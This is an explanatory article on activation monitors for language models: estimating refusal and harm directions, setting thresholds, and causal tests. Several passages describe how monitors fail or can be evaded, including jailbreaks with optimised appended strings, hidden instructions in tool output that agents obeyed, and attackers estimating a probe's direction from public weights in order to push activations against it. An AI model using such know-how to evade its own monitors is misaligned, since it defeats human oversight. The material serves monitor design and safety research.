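# Monitoring only the activation directions that separate safe from unsafe actions

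## What does it mean to monitor only the directions that separate two actions?

Activation monitoring means supervising a language model by reading the numbers it computes internally as it runs, instead of or alongside the text it produces. A small classifier turns those numbers into a score, and a score above a fixed limit raises an alarm, ideally before a harmful answer reaches the user or an AI agent carries out a harmful tool call (a command to other software, such as sending an email or deleting a file). *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) calls such classifiers a standard tool for watching language models in real time. They need little extra computation, because the model computes the numbers anyway. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained one to spot conversations in which a wrong answer could do real harm. It needed about a millionth of the computation of a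 comparable monitor built from a second language model.

A model computes thousands of these numbers for every word it processes, and most of them probably have no bearing on whether it is about to do something unsafe. To build a narrower monitor, a designer therefore picks two actions it must tell apart, such as complying with a request and refusing it, finds the few directions in which the model's internal state differs between the two, and discards everything else.

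### Activations, directions and projections

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written *h*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

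The useful units of *h* are directions, and groups of directions that a layer can use to store one kind of information separately from another. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so a single entry of *h* isn't special.

A direction is a vector *u* of length 1. The score of an activation *h* along it is the dot product *u·h*, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. For example, if *h* = (3, 1, 2) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6. Changing the last entry of *h* from 2 to 200 doesn't change the score, because the last entry of *u* is 0.

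A subspace consists of all the combinations of a few directions, and its dimension *k* is the number of independent directions in it. If the columns of a matrix *V* are *k* perpendicular unit vectors in the subspace, the projector *P* = *VV*ᵀ maps an activation *h* to its projection *Ph*, the part of *h* that lies in the subspace. In the small example, projecting onto the plane of the first two axes gives *Ph* = (3, 1, 0). A monitor that receives only *Ph* has no access to the remainder, *h* − *Ph* = (0, 0, 2).

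A decision pair is two alternative actions that a monitor must tell apart, and the separating subspace is the low-dimensional subspace in which their activations differ. A designer estimates this subspace from a contrast set, a collection of labelled examples of both actions. For example, in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured a model's leaning as the log-probability of "refuse" minus that of "comply". They looked for the directions along which activations varied with this margin, and found that two directions accounted for most of that variation.

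### From thermometers to lie detectors

The basic tool, the linear probe, is older than chat models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, because the probes take measurements without disturbing the network. On the network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block. Later layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

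Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the idea to safety. They recorded a language model's activations while it performed a function such as answering honestly, recorded them again under a contrasting instruction, and extracted a "reading vector" from the differences. They then took the dot product of this vector with new activations to score each token at each layer, and used the scores as an early lie detector. The score was high when a model denied a killing it had been told to conceal, and low when it admitted to copying homework. Zou's talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* compares the method to a brain scan, since researchers put the model in a situation that brings out the behaviour, record its activations, and look for the matching subspace. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a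 Single Direction*, tied refusal to a one-dimensional subspace in 13 open chat models, which made a one-direction monitor look feasible.

By 2025, the plain probe had become the standard baseline. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), written at OpenAI, compares its methods against logistic regression on the activations of one layer. The regression computes a weighted sum of the activation entries plus a constant, *w·h* + *b*, and converts the result into a probability.

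### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold, usually by running the monitor on known safe traffic and seeing how high the scores go. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a quantile, the value that only a share α of the safe calibration scores exceed, where α is the false-alarm budget. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe cases that do.

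Researchers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it is a poor guide to what they will catch.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 safe requests and 100 unsafe ones. Fifty of the safe requests, perhaps chemistry homework and crime fiction, score higher than every unsafe request. The other 950 score lower than every unsafe request. A random unsafe request therefore scores higher than a random safe one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a 1% FPR allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to be above most of those fifty safe requests, and the monitor catches none of the unsafe ones.

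| False alarms allowed | FPR | Unsafe requests caught | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 100 of 100 | 100% |

Real monitors can also have a high AUROC and still miss most or all attacks when few false alarms are allowed. The linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues fitted to Llama-2 had a mean AUROC of 0.950 over twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), but caught an average of 36.3% of them with the threshold set for 1% FPR. The probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 and caught about 43% at 1% FPR. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a probe on an agent's averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Gao's AUROC is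 over single runs, while the catch rate is over tasks of up to ten runs each, which probably widens the gap between them.

The FPR budget is strict because safe requests far outnumber unsafe ones. At a 1% FPR, a service that receives a million safe requests a day raises 10,000 false alarms daily. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because a monitor may check the same task many times. If each check has false-alarm probability *p* and the checks are independent, then *n* checks produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Gao calculates that this probability is 40% for ten checks when *p* is 5%. When *p* is 1%, it is still nearly 10%.

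The threshold's false-positive rate is also reliable only for traffic like the data used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated linear probes to a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of instructions, then ran them on real users' prompts, where they flagged between 12.4% and 19.8% of safe prompts, depending on the model. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is used on. It remains a problem whether the monitor uses few directions or many.

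### A linear probe already reads one direction

A linear probe monitors only one direction of an activation *h*, even if it was trained on all of *h*'s entries. Its score is *w·h* + *b*. Dividing *w* by its length gives a unit vector *u*, and the score becomes |*w*|(*u·h*) + *b*, which depends on *h* only through the dot product *u·h*. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an activation has 3,584 entries. Training on all of them determines the direction of *u*, but the trained probe ignores the 3,583 dimensions perpendicular to it, just as a monitor built around a refusal direction ignores the dimensions perpendicular to that direction.

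A probe confined to a *k*-dimensional subspace takes a weighted sum of the *k* coordinates *V*ᵀ*h*, with weights *a*. This sum, *a·*(*V*ᵀ*h*), equals (*Va*)*·h*, so this probe also reads a single direction, *Va*, which lies inside the subspace.

The designer therefore has two separate choices to make rather than one. The first is whether to search for the direction only in a small subspace or anywhere in activation space. The second is whether the monitor uses anything beyond a linear score.

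In theory, the best direction in the subspace cannot be better than the best direction overall, because an unrestricted probe can use every direction in the subspace too. Projection also cannot create information. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, by which each processing step can only preserve or lose information about the original input, and *Ph* is one more step. Gao applies the same reasoning to activations, which are a fixed function of the text the model has read, so in principle an unlimited observer of that text does not need them. If a narrow search does better in practice, it is because designers have limited data, or data that differ from what the monitor will receive.

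Whether extra dimensions matter at runtime depends on the form of the score. If harmful requests raise one coordinate of a two-dimensional subspace and deceptive answers raise the other, a rule that triggers an alarm when either coordinate is high uses both dimensions, while a weighted sum is a compromise between them. With a linear probe, a larger subspace therefore gives training more directions to select from, but the probe still uses only one direction at runtime.

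A narrow monitor is a runtime monitor that uses only the projection onto a separating subspace. An ordinary linear probe on one activation is also a narrow monitor, but its training can select any direction in the activation space. A wide monitor uses more than this projection, and there are several ways to build one.

| Monitor | What it uses at runtime | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | One number, *u·h* | Linear |
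| *k*-dimensional subspace | *k* numbers from one activation | Linear, or a rule that combines the *k* numbers |
| Many-layer, all-token probe | Activations from every layer and token | Often linear for each token, then a maximum or average |
| Nonlinear probe | One or more full activations | Curved boundaries, products of entries |
| Anomaly monitor | The distribution of normal activations | Distance from what is normal |

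Wu and Wei compare a narrow probe with a wider one. The narrow probe reads one layer at the last token and has 3,584 weights on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The wider probe reads every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the maximum. It has 100,352 weights, 28 times as many.

A designer fits an anomaly monitor to normal activations, without using a decision pair, and the monitor flags whatever departs from them. MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, is close to an anomaly monitor. It ranks a prompt, layer by layer, among 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts, and flags the prompt if its sequence of ranks departs from the benign pattern. Using more of the model did not reliably improve detection. On Llama-2, MTK caught 12.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% setting, a third of what the linear probe caught, but on the model Vicuna it caught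 36.9% and the probe caught 18.8%.

### Reasons to narrow the search, and reasons not to

The statistical argument for a small subspace is that it leaves a classifier less room to fit noise. Barring rare coincidences in the examples' positions, a linear classifier on *d* numbers can split *d* + 1 examples in every possible way, even when the labels are random. A perfect score on a thousand training examples therefore doesn't show that a probe with 3,584 weights has learned a real distinction. Alain and Bengio recommended reducing the number of features for this reason. In a two-dimensional subspace, only two weights and a threshold remain to be fitted. However, most probes already penalize large weights, which partly limits the same overfitting, and estimating the subspace also takes data. The problem may also shrink as models grow. In Wu and Wei's tests on true and false statements, the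 wide probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error on a half-billion-parameter model, but only 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model.

A designer may also hope to exclude spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not in general. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as a high-stakes message, even though they had filtered out training examples that relied too heavily on words like "emergency". A direction tied to what the model is about to do should not respond to such a word, unless the word also separates the two sides of the contrast set.

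Monitoring only these directions might also give a score whose meaning is known. A trained probe's direction is only known to correlate with its training labels, but if deleting a direction from the activations stops a model refusing, that direction has something to do with refusal. Zou and colleagues argued on these grounds that a method for reading activations deserves more trust when it can also control the model. The score may still mix several meanings, though, so an alarm could have more than one cause. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the subspace for one category of refusal, the model's tendency to refuse shifted in other categories as well, often by a comparable amount.

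The most obvious risk is that some dangers leave no trace in the chosen directions. A comply-or-refuse score helps little when the request looks innocent and the harm comes from how the agent carries it out. Attacks outside the training data can also be missed. On Llama-2, the linear probe of Tehabsim and colleagues caught 70.5% of jailbreaks on average at the 5% setting, but only 0.2% of one family, which appends an optimised string of text to a harmful request. A crude check for improbable text caught all of these. The probe had searched the full activation, so a single direction can miss a whole class of attack even when the search isn't limited to a small subspace.

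A designer can also pick the wrong direction. The word "refusal" may cover several things. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, and Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, describes a wider move from single directions to subspaces of several dimensions. If all the harmful examples in a contrast set concern weapons, for example, the resulting direction may represent weapons rather than harm. A monitor that measures only the chosen subspace collects no other data that could reveal the mistake.

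Finally, a narrow monitor may be easier to attack. The smallest change to the activation that lowers the score *u·h* by a given amount is a step of that length in the direction opposite to *u*, so an attacker who knows *u* knows which way to push. The same is true of a linear probe trained on the full activation, and McKenzie and colleagues note that probes in general are vulnerable to attack. But a separating direction may be easier for an attacker to guess. If the model's weights are public and the decision pair is obvious, an attacker can assemble a similar contrast set and estimate much the same direction without seeing the monitor.

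## How are the separating directions found?

Several methods compute a separating direction from a contrast set of activations in one layer. They differ mainly in how they treat the spread of the unsafe activations around their average, μ₁, and of the safe activations around their average, μ₀.

### Four recipes for one direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means, scaled to length 1:

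*u* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

Subtracting the average safe activation from the average unsafe one gives a separating direction, *u*, without any training. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that this method is exactly right if every unsafe activation equals its safe counterpart plus the same fixed vector. But it ignores how much activations vary within each class. If those in one class vary widely along *u*, the classes can overlap even when their averages are far apart.

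Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, does take spread into account. It adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, then with enough data *w* approaches a direction called Fisher's linear discriminant:

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each activation entry varies within a class and which entries vary together. When the entries vary independently, the formula divides each entry of the mean difference by that entry's variance, so noisy entries count for less. Under these assumptions, no other score has a higher AUROC.

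An activation often has more entries than the contrast set has examples, in which case Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, make Σ invertible by adding a constant λ to its diagonal. A large λ gives a direction close to the difference of means, and a smaller one corrects more for spread. Logistic regression still gives a direction, but many directions now separate the training examples perfectly. As the penalty on large weights shrinks, the direction it finds approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the examples closest to the gap.

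It is also possible to optimise AUROC more or less directly. A tiny change in *w* usually leaves the number of correctly ranked unsafe–safe pairs unchanged, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, therefore replaces the count with a smooth version:

*U*(*w*) = average of σ(*w*·(*x* − *y*)) over all unsafe *x* and safe *y*

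The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) rises gradually from 0 to 1, so a pair contributes nearly 1 if *x* scores well above *y* and nearly 0 if it scores well below. The procedure starts from the difference of means, then repeats two steps up to 300 times: it changes *w* slightly in the direction that increases the objective, and it rescales *w* to length 1. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. However, it gives every pair equal weight, while a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms depends mostly on the highest-scoring safe examples.

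Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Using it here requires matched pairs, such as the same request with a safe and an unsafe answer. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations), implements two versions. One applies PCA to the differences *d* between the two members of each pair. The other first subtracts the pair's midpoint from each member, which gives +*d*/2 and −*d*/2. A direction *v* and its opposite −*v* fit equally well, so the software flips the sign if positive examples score lower on average.

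PCA assumes that the decision is the largest source of variation among the differences. If one pair differs by (2, 5) and another by (2, −5), the difference of means is (2, 0), but both versions of PCA return the second axis. PCA also subtracts the average first, so if every pair differs by the same vector, the first version has no variation left to detect. The midpoint version avoids this problem because its vectors already average to zero.

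### How much the choice of recipe matters

The choice of method sometimes matters very little. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which separates reasoning from memorisation, found an average cosine of 0.85 (an angle of about 32°) between the difference of means and the trained probe's direction, and both separated the classes almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions for harmful requests on twelve small models, with 100 examples per class. The difference of means and the smoothed-AUROC direction were only 9° apart on average, with AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982. But at a 1% false positive rate, the difference of means caught 70.6% of harmful requests and the smoothed-AUROC direction caught 79.7%, so a small difference in direction can matter when the threshold is strict.

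For truthfulness and sentiment, the gap was much larger. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ, plus the plain difference of means, on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best λ had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Activations within each class presumably varied a lot along the mean difference, a case that the difference of means handles badly.

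The choice of token can matter more than the choice of fitting method. On four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction fitted to the activations at the last token of the formatted prompt with one fitted to the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens. The two directions were about 73° apart, although each still had an AUROC above 0.90 on the other's data. Deleting the last-token direction barely affected detection with the other method. A direction fitted this way therefore depends on how the activations are read, and the data don't identify a single "harm direction" that the model must be using.

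### A narrow monitor can still pick the wrong direction

Suppose an activation has only two entries. Axis 1 represents the decision and axis 2 the topic, with weapons at one end and cooking at the other. In training, unsafe activations average (1, 3) and safe ones average (−1, −3), with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis. The difference of means is (2, 6), which gives the unit direction (0.316, 0.949), so most of the score comes from the topic.

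For normally distributed scores with equal spread, AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the gap between the class averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along (0.316, 0.949) the gap is 6.3, so AUROC is almost 1. Along axis 1 the gap is only 2, so AUROC is 0.92. Based on the training data, a designer would have good reason to prefer (0.316, 0.949).

Suppose the link with topic reverses after deployment. Unsafe requests are disguised as recipes, and safe ones are history homework about weapons, so the unsafe average becomes (1, −3) and the safe average becomes (−1, 3). The gap along (0.316, 0.949) is then −5.1, and AUROC falls to about 0 because the monitor scores nearly every safe request as more dangerous than nearly every unsafe one. Axis 1 alone still gives an AUROC of 0.92.

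A better method doesn't fix this. Since both axes have the same spread, Fisher's discriminant gives the same direction as the difference of means. If the standard deviation of topic is 3 instead of 1, Fisher's direction becomes (0.949, 0.316). This direction performs better than the difference of means in both conditions, but it is still no better than chance after the reversal.

| Direction | Topic spread 1, as trained | Topic spread 1, reversed | Topic spread 3, as trained | Topic spread 3, reversed |
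|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Fisher's discriminant | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Axis 1 only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

All three monitors in the table are equally narrow, since each reads a single number. The last one is protected because its direction leaves out the topic, but the designer would have had no reason to choose that direction based on the training scores.

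Real contrast sets contain features like this. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the harmful training prompts all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones almost never did. Final punctuation alone separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.99, so it had to be removed before fitting. Matched pairs are a more general remedy. If every unsafe example has a safe partner on the same topic, the topic cancels out and the average difference is (2, 0), which is axis 1. Designers can also keep only components that carry over to a second task.

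### From a direction to a decision subspace

A difference of means is a single vector, so it gives only one dimension. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, prove that if *r* separate features distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour, the difference of means misses *r* − 1 of the dimensions however much data there is. They instead build the subspace with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They select the features whose average activity differs most between safe and unsafe examples and combine the corresponding directions. They use this subspace to fine-tune models, not to monitor them. The missing dimensions matter for a monitor if it combines several scores or if the mix of features changes during use.

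Sharma and colleagues use matched pairs and the model's own leaning to find a subspace for the choice between refusing and complying:

1. They take 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. Each request appears once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly.
2. At one layer, they subtract the last-token activation of the "comply" prompt from that of the "refuse" prompt. This gives a contrast vector Δᵢ for request *i*.
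3. They pool the contrast vectors from all categories, subtract the average, and apply PCA. Each component *v*ⱼ gives request *i* a score *s*ᵢⱼ = Δᵢ·*v*ⱼ.
4. They ask the model about the same request under a neutral instruction and compute the decision margin, *m*ᵢ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).
5. They rank the components by how strongly their scores correlate with the margin, ignoring the sign, and keep the top two. These two directions span the decision subspace.

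Step 5 avoids the main weakness of PCA by giving a low rank to components that vary a lot but have nothing to do with the decision. Step 3 is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the method in a monitor, because subtracting the average removes the shift that all the pairs share, which is the vector a difference of means would return. The decision subspace therefore captures how requests differ from one another and can miss what they have in common.

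To study each category separately, Sharma and colleagues remove the decision subspace from the contrast vectors and apply PCA to each category's remaining vectors, again keeping two components. They compare the resulting planes using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one plane and any line in the other. The second is the angle between the two lines that are perpendicular to these within their own planes. If the columns of *A* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one plane, and the columns of *B* are the same for the other, the singular values of *A*ᵀ*B* are the cosines of these angles. The overlap is the average squared cosine, which is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. The floor and a wall share one line and are otherwise perpendicular, so their angles are 0° and 90° and their overlap is 0.5.

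### Can a monitor watch one behaviour alone?

Sharma and colleagues applied this method to six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They deleted one category's plane from the activations and measured how far the decision margin moved, both for that category and for the others. For this test they used planes estimated before removing the decision subspace, so some of the effect on other categories comes from deleting a signal that all of them use. The numbers for the three smaller models are averages over the last twelve layers:

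| Model | Overlap between categories | Margin change, own category | Margin change, other categories | Largest change in another category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 |

A change of 4 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 55. Deleting random planes changed the margin by no more than 0.025, so the effects don't come from removing just any two dimensions. The larger models also showed strong effects across categories, and so did tests on a set of jailbreak requests and on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

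The effects were often asymmetric. On the jailbreak requests, deleting Gemma-2-9B's plane for sexual content lowered the refusal margin by 4.23 for sexual content and by 3.74 for disinformation. Deleting the plane for disinformation raised the margin for sexual content by 0.58. The overlap between two planes is the same whichever one is deleted, so it can't explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a category has more influence on the others when its plane lies closer to the decision subspace. The smaller models broadly fit that explanation, but among the larger ones the trend was weaker and sometimes reversed, so the cause of the asymmetry remains unclear.

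The overlap is the more useful number for a monitor because it measures the average share of an activation's squared movement that shows up in one category's plane when the activation moves randomly within the other's. Two random planes in Llama-3-8B have an overlap of about 0.0005. The planes for copyright and deceptive requests have an overlap of 0.67, so a monitor for copyright requests would also respond to much of what happens in the plane for deceptive ones.

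The planes are also hard to tell apart statistically. When Sharma and colleagues re-estimated each category's plane from resampled data, the overlap between estimates of the same plane was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. In the Llama and Mistral models, planes for different categories overlap about as much. With 100 requests per category, a designer could easily build a "copyright monitor" that actually detects refusals in general.

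Adding dimensions doesn't seem to help isolate one category from the others. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, deleting a single direction per category moved that category's own margin by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. Deleting two directions moved them by 4.3 and 3.8, and deleting three moved them by 4.2 and 5.1. A designer who needs alarms for only one behaviour should therefore put examples of neighbouring behaviours on the safe side of the contrast set, then check how often they set off the alarm.

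### Predicting a decision and causing it

A direction predicts a decision if scores along it separate the two outcomes, and it causes the decision if changing the activation along it changes what the model does. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly argues that a successful probe is evidence that information is present, but that only an intervention can provide evidence that the model uses it.

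The direction that best predicts a decision is often a poor choice for changing it. Suppose entry 1 of an activation holds the decision plus some noise, entry 2 holds only the same noise, and later layers use entry 1 to get the decision. The best probe subtracts entry 2 from entry 1 to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1), scaled to length 1. But the classes differ only in entry 1, so the part of a push that goes along entry 2 doesn't affect the decision. The difference of means, (1, 0), predicts the decision less accurately but changes it more for a push of the same size.

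*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) showed on LLaMA-2-13B that two directions can classify test statements about equally well but differ in how much they change the model's output. Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label statements as true or false, and added a probe's direction to its activations on false statements. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Among probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the gap depends on the model.

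A stronger push can have a larger effect simply because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by comparing directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. On truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. On sentiment, the two had about the same effect.

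Other results are also mixed. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the directions for detecting and controlling output format are nearly 0° apart, while those for hallucination are about 83° apart. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the split between directions that detect a behaviour well and directions that control it well held for two behaviours and reversed for a third, possibly because of the data and how the probes averaged over tokens.

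A monitor only has to predict, so it can work without a causal direction. Llorente-Saguer tested models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, and AUROC for harmful requests changed by less than 0.01. A causal test adds a check that the training data can't provide. In the two-axis example, pushing activations along the topic axis would leave the decision unchanged, which would expose the problem despite the AUROC of almost 1. A causal direction may also work better under distribution shift. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that the difference of means influenced a model's output more than logistic regression did, and suggests that this may help explain why it also held up better on new data.

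Passing a causal test doesn't prove that a direction represents the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from probable and improbable text that contained no true or false statements, and it still scored 0.70 on LLaMA-2-13B. A good test therefore needs controls. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much more an intervention changes the probability of correct words than of random ones, which distinguishes a specific effect from a general disturbance.

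Using the causal direction as the monitor can reduce accuracy, as the AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means show. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the plain difference of means to trace causes inside the model and a version corrected for spread to measure accuracy. A monitor's designer could do something similar by using causal tests to choose the subspace's directions, then fitting an ordinary probe inside it.

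## Is the choice between complying and refusing a single direction?

The idea that refusal has a single direction dates from 2024, when Arditi and colleagues changed chat models' activations along one direction per model. Strengthening that direction made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones. One direction was enough to change the decision, but others might have worked too. This one also might not represent refusal, and Arditi and colleagues wrote that it could instead represent "harm" or "danger". Later research has examined both possibilities, and the second matters more for a monitor.

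### Counting the directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched activation space for cones in which every direction controls refusal. Each cone contains all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights, so a two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how well each one controlled refusal. More of these directions worked poorly in cones with more dimensions, although the decline was smaller in larger models.

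Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Moving the activations along one doesn't change their score along the other in the same layer, but later layers are nonlinear and can mix the two. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations also pointed less strongly along the other in later layers. They then looked for directions where suppressing any one barely changes the others' cosine with the activations at every layer. They found several that still influenced refusal, though the effect shrank as they added more directions.

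In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate direction to each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were too incomplete to answer, that the model was unable to carry out, or that treated it as human. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations on 32 prompts that called for a refusal and on 32 that didn't. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6 (an angle of 53° to 66°), and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were closer to one another than to the rest.

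Despite these angles, the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. They used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign, and the unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones. Because the model refuses almost everything at that strength, differences between the directions are hard to see. The other two models did show some differences. The direction for incomplete requests raised Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful prompts to only 65%, and left Qwen-7B's at 50%.

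The directions differed more clearly in how they made the model refuse. Some produced remarks about not being human, while others produced moral judgments or professional disclaimers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) measures this on Gemma-2-9B. When the model was refusing questions about itself, adding a harm-related direction raised the frequency of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, and the model still refused.

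Suppressing directions had more selective effects. Joad and colleagues found that suppressing one category's direction usually changed few refusals in a test set that mixed all the categories. This seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that deleting one category's plane moves other categories' margins almost as much as its own. But a margin can move a long way without changing the answer, so both results may be right.

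Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) got a much lower count in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, and used singular value decomposition to measure how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors fill. This method finds the perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of the vectors' summed squared lengths. In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of that total.

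A short calculation shows how different this is from the result for refusal. If *n* vectors have equal length and every pair has the same cosine *c*, the first direction accounts for this share of the total:

*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

If the first direction accounts for 95% with 55 vectors, the cosine between them must be about 0.95, so the probes are nearly identical. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of roughly 0.5. With 11 vectors at a cosine of 0.5, the first direction accounts for only 55%, and it takes ten directions to reach 95%.

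The training data probably explain part of the similarity between the harm probes. Each was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and all 55 used the same ten harmless ones, so every probe could partly learn what was unusual about those ten. Average accuracy was 90% on test data from the same sources but fell to 65% on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets. But Joad and colleagues also reused harmless prompts across most categories, so that can't fully explain the similarity. Their categories were more varied, and they read the residual stream, whereas Shah and colleagues mainly read the output of the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

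The low count also doesn't mean that only one direction contains information about harm. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, and the new probes were also highly accurate.

### How one direction can look like many

These results are compatible because they answer different questions:

| Source | What was measured | Result |
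|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Whether changing one direction changes refusal | One is enough |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | How many directions can change refusal | Cones of up to five dimensions |
| Joad and colleagues | The average difference for each kind of refusal | 11 distinct directions with a shared part |
| Shah and colleagues | How similar probes for 55 kinds of harm are | Nearly one direction |

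Suppose a model's later layers determine whether it refuses by computing a score along a single direction *r*. Adding a vector *v* to the activation changes that score by *v·r*, so any vector with a positive dot product makes refusal more likely. Let *r* be (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5 in a five-dimensional space. Each axis has a cosine of 0.45 with *r*, and every direction in the cone between the axes has at least that. A researcher who added vectors to this model's activations would find a five-dimensional cone of refusal directions, even though the decision depends on one number.

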